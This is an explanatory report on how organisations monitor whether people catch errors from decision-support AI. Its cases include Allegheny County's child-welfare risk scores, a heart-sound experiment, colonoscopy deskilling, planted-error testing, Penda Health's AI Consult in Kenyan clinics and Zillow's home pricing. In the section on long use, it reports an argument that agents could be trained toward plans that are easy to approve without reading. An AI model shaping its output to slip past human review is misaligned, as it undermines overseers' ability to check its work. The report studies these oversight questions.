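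The college has also begun developing an accreditation process for AI in radiology. Fang and colleagues want it to include real-time monitoring, and suggest that policymakers require suppliers to make this possible before hospitals can use their products. They have an interest in the outcome, since they designed one of the methods. Still, their suggestion about suppliers makes sense, because in Scotland the researchers could see that the recall rate had jumped but relied on the supplier to calculate new thresholds.

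## Whether users notice worse recommendations

Monitoring based on radiologists' reports misses the errors that radiologists accept, so the share of wrong recommendations that users override (the catch rate) matters. Two studies of users who received bad advice seem to conflict. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania often made sensible decisions when a fault gave them wrong risk scores, but in an experiment with physicians, most did not report that their AI had become worse, even when asked.

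### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Call workers in Allegheny County answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. They either screen a case in, which means a social worker investigates, or screen it out. The law requires an investigation in some cases, such as reports of sexual abuse. For the rest, workers rely on what the caller tells them and on county records, which contain hundreds of items about the people involved.

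In August 2016 the county introduced software that condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

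Some time after launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero. The software could therefore treat a family with several earlier welfare cases as having none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) reran the models on the stored records to calculate the scores workers should have seen. Most displayed scores had been right or nearly right, but some removal scores had been more than 12 points too low.

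| Cases | Share that workers screened in |
|---|---|
| Deserved the mandatory label, before launch | 58% |
| Deserved the mandatory label, after launch | 71% |
| Had the label on screen | 66% |
| Had the label on screen by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 on screen, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Score of 11–15 on screen, too low | Almost 60% |

Workers used the scores but did not always follow them. They screened in about 45% of all cases both before and after launch, but chose more of the high-risk ones after it. They overrode the mandatory label 43% of the time when it was a mistake, compared with 34% of the time across all labelled cases. They were much better at recognising scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they screened in cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct ones.

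The investigations support the workers' decisions. Among the cases they screened in with a displayed score of 11–15, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. However, there are no such results for the cases that workers screened out, because those cases were not investigated.

The study cannot show that workers recognised wrong scores. They may have given the score little weight and relied on the call, which would produce much the same pattern. The wrong scores did not occur at random, so the affected cases may also have differed in other ways. The recalculated score is what the model should have produced, which may differ from the child's true risk.

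The recalculation may also have made workers look better than they were. It used records that could have changed since the call, for example if the county had identified a different adult as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had little effect on the scores. But an investigation could reveal this kind of information, and so raise the recalculated scores of cases that workers had chosen to investigate.

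One result fits this explanation. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, workers screened in 71% on average, and the share was roughly the same whatever score they saw. Before launch, when workers had no scores, they investigated 58% of such families. They therefore apparently investigated high-risk families more often with a misleadingly low score than with no score at all, although a misleadingly low score should not increase investigations.

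There is also no sign that the workers identified the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have done so if the software had displayed the inputs behind each score. A worker can decide a case correctly without realising that the software is broken, in which case nobody repairs it.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

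At the start, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so they would have done better by copying it. They must have overridden at least a tenth of its right answers. In the last stage every recommendation was wrong, so a physician could be right only by overriding it. The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that physicians corrected, was therefore the same as their accuracy, about 58%. If they had only two answers to choose from, guessing would have given 50%, so this is not very impressive.

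Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) said without prompting that the AI had become worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. One group had to form their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to keep people from simply agreeing with the AI. In the last stage this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few physicians, but it is no evidence that the technique helps.

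Six complaints could still be enough to alert a hospital. If each user independently has a 12.5% chance of reporting a fault, the probability that none of 48 users reports it is 0.875⁴⁸, or about 0.2%. With ten users, that probability is 26%. If somebody collects them, user reports are therefore a useful alarm for a large hospital but a poor one for a small clinic. However, most real faults would produce fewer complaints than an AI that is always wrong.

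### Why the results differ

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. It can make people act on a false alarm, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments that found both effects in breast screening. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

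| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

In another experiment, ten British readers looked at scans with cancers that the AI had missed. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

The Allegheny workers may have avoided some of this because they could talk to the caller and look up the records that the software had misread as zero. The physicians could listen to the heart sound, but in the last stage the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, so even a careful physician had conflicting evidence.

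Some of the physicians' errors may therefore have come from difficult cases and not from bad advice. To separate the two, researchers can ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed three experiments that did this. Here are the results for cases in which the AI was wrong:

| Task | Right before seeing the advice | Right after seeing the advice |
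|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 51% | 34% |
| Diagnosing skin conditions | 51% | 44% |
| Planning trips | 47% | 46% |

In all three tasks, people were wrong about half the time before the AI gave any advice. Researchers who recorded only the final answers would have attributed far too many errors to the AI.

Experience seems to help users reject wrong advice from an AI, but partly because experts change their minds less often, even when the AI is right. The participants in the skin experiment had an average of 15.5 years of experience in dermatology. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the non-experts judging art. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts.

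In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays each, two of them with wrong advice. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis for both X-rays with wrong advice. Accuracy did not depend on whether the advice appeared to come from an AI or from a radiologist.

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were wrong in both cases with wrong advice "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show who is susceptible. Radiologists were right in about half of these cases. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being right in each case, 25% would get both wrong by chance.

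Training may not solve the problem either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately. The Allegheny workers had the advantage of learning to make these decisions before the software existed. It is unclear whether people who joined later would do as well.

A sudden decline could be easier to notice than a gradual one, but it also gives people less time to adjust. Liu reports a chess experiment in which the AI's quality fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of 30 turns. The share of good moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five turns, then recovered to 33% in the last five. The players had begun to adapt, but only four of 48 got back to at least 90% of their earlier performance. None of these studies compared a fast decline with a slow one of the same size, so the effect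 of speed is still unclear.

The evidence on feedback is better. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. The fifth conversation tested how much people trusted the model by then.

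When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the model that had been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had been wrong 48%, so people did not learn to distrust the bad model. Many users of decision-support systems also lack prompt feedback, because the correct answers become known only later (label delay).

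The tasks also differ, in that a heart-sound classification is either right or wrong, whereas the Allegheny score estimates a future risk and is only one of several things a worker should consider. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mainly in tasks with a knowable answer. Studies of predictions about people's future behaviour have more often found algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system after seeing it make mistakes.

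Feedback has the strongest support of these explanations, because Jones and colleagues varied it directly. It probably doesn't explain the Allegheny result, since workers there could not quickly learn whether a score had been right. Their access to the call and the original records seems more important, but nobody has tested this by taking that information away.

### Whether long use weakens oversight

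In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that people need to oversee it. They focus mainly on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person to approve some of those steps. People who receive too many requests stop reading them closely. They also get less practice at the work itself, although they will need that skill when the agent fails. If developers then treat quick approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce plans that are easy to approve without reading.

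Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up.

The experiments on automation bias support the claim that people check less carefully while they use AI. Skill loss is a different problem, because it would persist after they stopped using AI. The best evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can highlight possible ones on the screen.

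*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. According to Scientific American, the Polish researchers suggest that constant use of AI may make doctors less motivated and less focused. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which also affects how much they find.

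A prospective trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
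|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly. A loss as large as the Polish one is also unlikely for the experienced doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), while the Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69.

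But the trial could have missed a loss of skill at finding growths smaller than 5 mm, which are among those AI helps doctors find. The AI also did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it.

Outside medicine, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that people who used a chatbot to identify misinformation for four weeks became worse at identifying it on their own. Overall, the evidence is too mixed to predict whether a hospital's staff will lose skills. A hospital can find out by having staff do some cases without AI at regular intervals and comparing the results over time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice anyway, to maintain people's skills.

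### Blind second reviews

A hospital has to measure the catch rate separately because it cannot be worked out from the override rate alone. A second person can judge a random sample of real cases without seeing the recommendation or the first user's decision, as in the blind readings of scans. The sample has to include cases in which the first user accepted the recommendation. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal, in which experts would check random samples of medical AI's work after launch.

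Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong and users catch 60% of those. A review of 1,000 cases would then find about 100 wrong recommendations, of which users had overridden about 60. Only these 100 cases help to estimate the catch rate, so its 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

Mistakes by the second reviewers can also distort the result. Suppose they identify all 100 wrong recommendations but also reject 5% of the 900 right ones, or 45. The hospital then counts 145 errors. Users overrode 60 of the 100 real errors. If they also override 5% of right recommendations, they overrode about two of the 45 false errors. The measured catch rate is therefore 62 / 145, or 43%, although the true rate is 60%. To avoid this, the hospital should have a third person settle cases where the second reviewer disagrees with the recommendation.

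### Planted cases

A quicker method is to plant wrong recommendations and count how many of them users catch. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described in 2016 how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its airport X-ray operators in a similar way, by adding images of fictional guns or explosives to images of real bags. Real threats are so rare that an airport could hardly measure detection without planted ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the method is also meant to improve detection and that many countries require it.

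If users catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 60% and its 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.068, or about 7 points

The true rate is therefore probably between 53% and 67%. If the hospital repeats the test with another 200 errors, the margin of error for the difference between the two rates is nearly 10 points, so the hospital could easily miss a fall from 60% to 55%.

These margins assume that decisions are independent. If 20 users each receive ten planted errors and each user's decisions are slightly correlated (ρ = 0.05 in the earlier correction for clustering), the margin grows from 7 to about 8 points. For a single user with ten planted errors, the margin is about 30 points, so a test of this size can estimate how often a department notices errors but is too imprecise to rank its members.

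Small hospitals would need a long time to plant 200 errors. With 40 real recommendations a day and one planted error for every 100 of them, it would take 500 days. Planting one for every ten would take only 50 days, but if 10% of the real recommendations were wrong, users would see errors in 18% of cases instead of 10%. This might make them more alert than usual, which could be good for patients but would make the measured catch rate higher than the normal rate.

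The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that planted images in baggage screening sometimes look unrealistic because they contain visible artefacts or show implausible situations. A screener who recognises these flaws may score well on the test and still miss a real weapon. A hospital could avoid this problem by planting past recommendations that turned out to be wrong.

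A test that plants errors to see whether users notice them should also include past recommendations that were right, because someone who overrides everything will catch every planted error. In the art experiment that Liu reanalysed, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, so catching many errors does not by itself show that someone is using the advice well.

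Somebody also has to collect and use the test results. GAO found that some airports had not reported required test data on screeners' ability to identify prohibited items between 2009 and 2014. TSA officials said they did not systematically analyse the results for national trends.

### Costs and ethics

Planted cases take much less time than blind reviews. At six minutes each, 200 planted errors take 20 hours of users' time, plus the work of preparing them. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, second reviewers would have to spend 200 hours reading 2,000 cases to find 200 real errors. Occasional blind reviews are still necessary because they measure how often the system is wrong and how well users catch its real errors.

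The main ethical problem is that somebody might act on a planted error. An airport can tell the operator at once that the gun was fictional and inspect the real bag as usual, but a false recommendation about a real patient could lead to the wrong treatment before anyone intervenes. Hospitals should therefore plant complete past cases under invented names, block any orders users place for them and reveal the correct answer immediately. This is feasible when users work through a list of scans or records, but not when they have the patient in front of them.

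De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to give child-welfare workers wrong scores in a field trial. An agency could instead have workers judge old calls in a training session, but they would know that no child was at risk and might behave differently.

A planted case also takes time away from a real one. This matters most in a busy week, when a hospital also most needs to know whether users are still catching errors. The hospital could reasonably plant only a few cases in each busy week, combine the results over a season, and stop planting them when patients are waiting for urgent care.

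Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend planted errors for AI agents, warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to judge employees. People may also change how they work because of the tests, for instance by overriding more recommendations when they are unsure. A hospital should tell staff in advance that it plants cases and how it will use the results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. Neely also recommends that organisations set limits at which a person must decide instead of the machine, but this helps only if the person can judge the case without it.

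## A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

When an override rate falls, users may be making better decisions, or they may have stopped questioning the advice. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, saw such a fall in 2025. Its clinicians use AI Consult, a language-model assistant that reviews their notes and warns them about possible mistakes. Over an 11-week rollout, the share of visits that ended with a serious warning unresolved fell by almost half. Penda had coached its clinicians to lower this figure, so the fall alone doesn't show that patients got better care.

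### How AI Consult reviews a visit

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. In the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Some officers asked for advice only when a case seemed difficult, so the assistant could not catch mistakes in cases they wrongly thought were easy.

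The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The officer fills in a field of the electronic record, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on to another field.
2. The software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, together with a prompt. The prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarises Kenyan guidelines and gives examples of each kind of warning.
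3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
4. If the officer changes the entry, the model reviews it again and returns a new colour.

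In one visit, an officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The officer removed the drug after a red warning that there was no sign of the kind of infection it treats. Officers can also override a red warning by acknowledging it and changing nothing.

### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Penda randomly assigned the assistant to half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. In the end, 57 officers had it and 49 did not. The rollout ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025, and the main comparison covers visits from March onwards. The paper gives the total as 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

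A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the assistant. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Korom and colleagues report the relative reductions in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, and the error rates in this table are calculated from those figures.

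| Errors in | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the assistant and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had no outcome data for about 60% of patients. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those given medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to go elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

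Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied patients' health in a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which followed 9,691 patients of 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

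The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest benefit. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer says the assistant led her to an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A few such cases would matter a great deal to the families but would hardly change a comparison based on 196 failures.

### Warnings left in red

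Penda's main measure of whether officers acted on the warnings was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final result for at least one category was red. It resembles an override rate but counts visits instead of warnings, so a visit is left in red even if the officer resolves four of five red warnings. The rate can also be high because officers never saw the warnings or did not read them.

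For officers without the assistant, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its results without showing them, so Penda could calculate the same rates for both groups. A visit "started red" if the first result for at least one category was red.

| | Start of rollout | End of rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, with the assistant | 35–40% | 20% |
| Left in red, without it | 35–40% | 40% |
| Started red, with the assistant | 45% | 35% |
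| Started red, without it | 45–50% | 45–50% |

At first the warnings made almost no difference. Penda's staff watched officers at work and found the software was slow because the number of simultaneous requests had grown. They rewrote it so the average response took less than three seconds. They also edited the prompt so the assistant no longer called for tests the clinics could not do. Some officers were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

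From March, Penda added more active encouragement. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the assistant and coached the others every week. Each officer also saw their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers'. Because the software had improved shortly before, the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster, more relevant warnings.

Officers also varied widely around the average. At the 10th percentile, among the officers who left the fewest warnings unresolved, the rate fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile it rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had generally lost interest.

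One death shows why a clinic should record whether a warning reached the officer. Early in the rollout, an infant with low oxygen died after the assistant issued several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Red warnings did not yet appear reliably on screen, and Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements, so nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

### Better care or more deference

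The share of visits that started red fell from about 45% to 35% after the rollout, and the share that ended red fell from about 37.5% to 20%. Officers had therefore done more than learn to obey the pop-ups, which would have lowered only the share that ended red. A rough calculation separates the two effects. Initially, the ratio of visits that ended red to visits that started red was 0.83. If that ratio had stayed the same, 35% × 0.83 = 29% of visits would have ended red after the rollout. About half of the fall in visits that ended red therefore came from fewer initial warnings, and the rest came from officers resolving a larger share of them. This assumes that visits that ended red had usually started red.

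The group without the assistant helps to rule out the possibility that Penda's edits to the prompt simply made the assistant more lenient, because fewer visits would then have ended red in both groups.

The blind ratings are the best evidence of better care. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and the reduction in testing errors did not grow. Care also tended to be worse in visits with red results. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment rating was left at red, 54% where it was left at yellow and 34% where it was left at green. For the choice of tests, colour was unrelated to the physicians' ratings, so resolving a red warning about tests is little evidence of better care.

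But the same ratings show why a clinic should not aim for a left-in-red rate of zero. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits whose diagnosis was left in red, and none in the other 54%. The officer may have been right to disagree with the assistant in some of those visits, and ranking officers by their left-in-red rate pressures them to accept its advice anyway.

To measure deference, a clinic has to know what officers do when the assistant is wrong. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, a panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought only 28% of the officers' decisions about the advice were justified. In this trial, which added no incentives to use the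 assistant, officers seem to have followed the advice too little.

The result also shows a weakness of simple override counts. Officers completely ignored 232 of the 1,000 warnings, but the panel considered 716 decisions unjustified. So in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions, the officer had followed at least some of the advice. A record with only "accepted" and "overridden" as options could hide most of them.

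Only 42 of the 1,000 warnings contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, too few to measure the catch rate well. Even if Penda knew what the officers had done in all 42 cases, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits that used the 2024 version of the assistant. It gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and officers fully or partly adopted that advice in 67 of them (58%). Officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

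This difference looks like serious automation bias, but part of it may come from how the reviewers counted. Agweyu and colleagues found that most cases with major safety concerns involved omissions, such as the assistant endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer could be counted as following such advice without changing anything, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing the notes.

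Officers may also have improved their notes more than their care. By the end of the rollout, the median note was 600 characters long with the assistant and 490 without it. The physicians judged only what the notes contained, so an officer who had always asked about vomiting but now wrote down the answer would seem to be giving better care. In the randomised trial, too, the assistant clearly improved the notes but had no clear benefit for patients' health.

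The evidence points more towards officers recording better decisions than towards blind deference to the assistant, but it is much weaker on whether patients benefited. Penda could learn more by having physicians review a random sample of decisions that officers changed after a red warning. If nearly all the changes are improvements, a falling left-in-red rate is a good sign. If many replace a sound decision with a worse one, Penda should stop rewarding officers for a low rate.

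### Free text, new models and edited prompts

A bank can compare a credit score with later repayments, but AI Consult writes a short piece of advice, and several different answers may be acceptable. Even physicians often disagree about whether there was an error. Korom and colleagues had two physicians rate each of 1,387 visits and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

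The kappa for physicians' agreement on treatment errors was 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Since about half the visits had a treatment error, two physicians would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so this kappa means that they agreed in about 61% of visits.

The reviewers of the 2024 version dealt with this by allowing a range of answers during training. Four physicians first agreed on reference answers for 30 records. Trainee reviewers could usually differ from these by one step on the scale but could not change a yes to a no.

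The model behind the assistant can also change while the product looks the same. Penda uses GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service and designed AI Consult so that it could switch to another model. OpenAI reports that performance on HealthBench, its test for health-related tasks, doubled between GPT-4o and a later model, o3. A better model might give better advice, but its threshold between yellow and red might also be different.

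If an update turns a quarter of the visits that would have been left in red to yellow, the left-in-red rate falls from 20% to 15% even though officers behave as before. Comparison with a group in shadow mode would show that the update caused the drop, because that group's rate would fall from 40% to 30% at the same time. Once every officer has the assistant, there is no such group to compare with.

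Editing the prompt can have the same effect. Penda added examples so that missing vital signs, such as temperature, would trigger a red warning. Penda also made the assistant more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because officers were getting too many red warnings about them. Obong’o and colleagues report that overly long prompts made the 2024 version's advice less accurate and less useful.

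In their review of the 2024 version, Agweyu and colleagues call for continuous monitoring, partly because suppliers often update their models. A clinic should therefore store the model and prompt versions with every warning. The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and a version-controlled prompt, so its results can be linked to a particular configuration.

### Rerunning the same test cases

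Penda's staff tested the 2024 version's prompts on representative cases before launching it. A clinic that keeps a fixed set of such cases can rerun them whenever the model, the prompt or the surrounding software changes.

1. The clinic selects perhaps 500 past visits and removes anything that identifies the patients. It includes rare emergencies and local details that have caused mistakes. The 2024 version once read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the officer meant "fair general condition", and it mistook a Kenyan cough syrup for an antibiotic.
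2. Physicians agree on the acceptable colours for each case and on what the advice must or must not contain.
3. The clinic runs the current version twice. Language models choose their words partly at random, so some results will differ even though nothing has changed.
4. It runs the new version and compares the results case by case. It also measures the response time.
5. A physician reads every result that has become worse. A single new failure in a life-threatening case may be enough to reject the update.

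The case-by-case comparison matters because the total can hide how much has changed. Here are two invented updates that both reduce the number of correct colours from 450 to 440:

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong after | 12 | 30 |
| Wrong before, right after | 2 | 20 |
| Cases that changed | 14 | 50 |
| Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance | 1.3% | 20% |

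If an update made the assistant neither better nor worse, each changed result would be as likely to be better as worse. McNemar's test compares the changed results with those even odds. Update A has probably made the assistant worse. Update B might not have, but it changed the result in a tenth of all cases, and officers may lose confidence if similar patients suddenly get different advice. One Penda officer complained that the assistant "keeps on changing the approach of management" even without an update.

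A fixed set of test cases also becomes outdated as diseases, drugs and guidelines change. If staff keep editing the prompt until it passes those cases, the results will overstate the quality of the advice, so the clinic should keep some cases hidden from them. It can also run a new version in shadow mode for a week, without showing officers the advice, to see how it handles current patients. Neither test shows how officers will respond to the new advice.

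### Language models as graders

Physicians need a long time to read hundreds of answers after every edit, so a clinic may want another language model to grade the answers. Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions as the physicians. This table compares their ratings of the history and examination.

| | Within one point of a physician's score | Kappa for whether there was an error |
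|---|---|---|
| Another physician | 78% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 0.28 |
| o3 | 87% | 0.31 |

The models agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with each other, but the percentages overstate the agreement. A grader that gave every visit a 3 would be within one point of every physician who chose 2, 3 or 4. The kappa values, which correct for chance agreement, are all low.

The models also rated the assistant as more beneficial than the physicians did, putting the reduction in treatment errors at 22% (GPT-4.1) and 19% (o3), compared with the physicians' 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Officers with the assistant had spent weeks writing notes that passed one OpenAI model's checks, and other OpenAI models may have rated the same kind of notes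 highly.

A grader's mistakes can make the assistant appear to reduce errors when it does not. Suppose half of all visits contain a treatment error, with or without the assistant. The grader detects 80% of the errors in ordinary notes but only 70% in the longer, tidier notes that officers write with the assistant, and it raises no false alarms. The measured error rates are then 40% and 35%, a relative reduction of 12.5%. The clinic can detect this problem only by comparing the grader's judgments with physicians' judgments separately for each kind of note. If the clinic uses the grader to compare two versions of the assistant, it should check the grader separately on each version's advice.

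Officers' ratings are easier to collect than physicians' reviews but less informative. For the 2024 version, 99.5% of the ratings were positive, although physicians found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the visits they reviewed. For the 2025 version, officers rated only 12.5% of responses. The share of negative ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later, so a sudden rise could still be a reason to rerun the test cases.

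## Zillow's home-buying algorithm in 2021

Penda can ask physicians to review a visit within days, but a company that buys homes to resell can't tell whether it paid a sensible price for one until it sells. Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, used an algorithm to price homes and bought 9,680 of them between July and September 2021. On 2 November it announced that it had paid more for homes than it now expected to get back and would close the business, Zillow Offers. By then purchases had jumped, the housing market had changed and analysts had less influence on prices. Managers had also decided to bid higher, and investors are suing the company over what it told them about this.

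### How Zillow set a price

Zillow Offers started in April 2018. It paid homeowners cash, made repairs and put the homes back on the market. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a ruling by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in the investors' lawsuit, describes the original pricing process:

1. A homeowner looks up the Zestimate, Zillow's automated estimate of the home's current value, and asks for an offer.
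2. A pricing expert adjusts the estimate and sends Zillow a recommendation.
3. Computer models predict how long the home will take to sell and how its value will change in the meantime.
4. Zillow makes an initial offer, which the homeowner can accept or decline.

The expert's adjustment mattered because the Zestimate was often far off. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives a median error of 7.26% for homes that are not on the market, so half of those estimates were off by more than that. In February 2021 Zillow began basing initial offers on the Zestimate in some markets. According to the investors, this removed the pricing expert from the process there.

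The third step was the most exposed to drift. Zillow aimed to come within 2% of breaking even. On its November earnings call, it told investors that this required accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead (Zillow, 2021). Tucker (2021) testified to Congress that annual growth in US home values had risen from less than 4% in February 2020 to more than 13% in May 2021. At 13% a year, a home worth $400,000 gains about $16,000 in four months. If prices stop rising on the day of purchase, a forecast that assumes this growth will continue is about 4% too high, even if the estimate of the current value was right.

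### Purchases, sales and losses

Zillow aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month by 2024, and it was behind its competitors Opendoor and Offerpad, which had started earlier. In the two quarters before it raised its offers, it bought an average of 1,823 homes per quarter. The table combines Zillow's published figures with some calculated from them. The last quarter's purchases come from an average in the court ruling.

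| 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Unsold at end of quarter | Return on homes sold, before interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 3,805 | 2,086 | 3,142 | +5.8% |
| July–September | 9,680 | 3,032 | 9,790 | +2.4% |
| October–December | About 8,590 | 8,353 | About 10,030 | −5% to −7% (forecast) |

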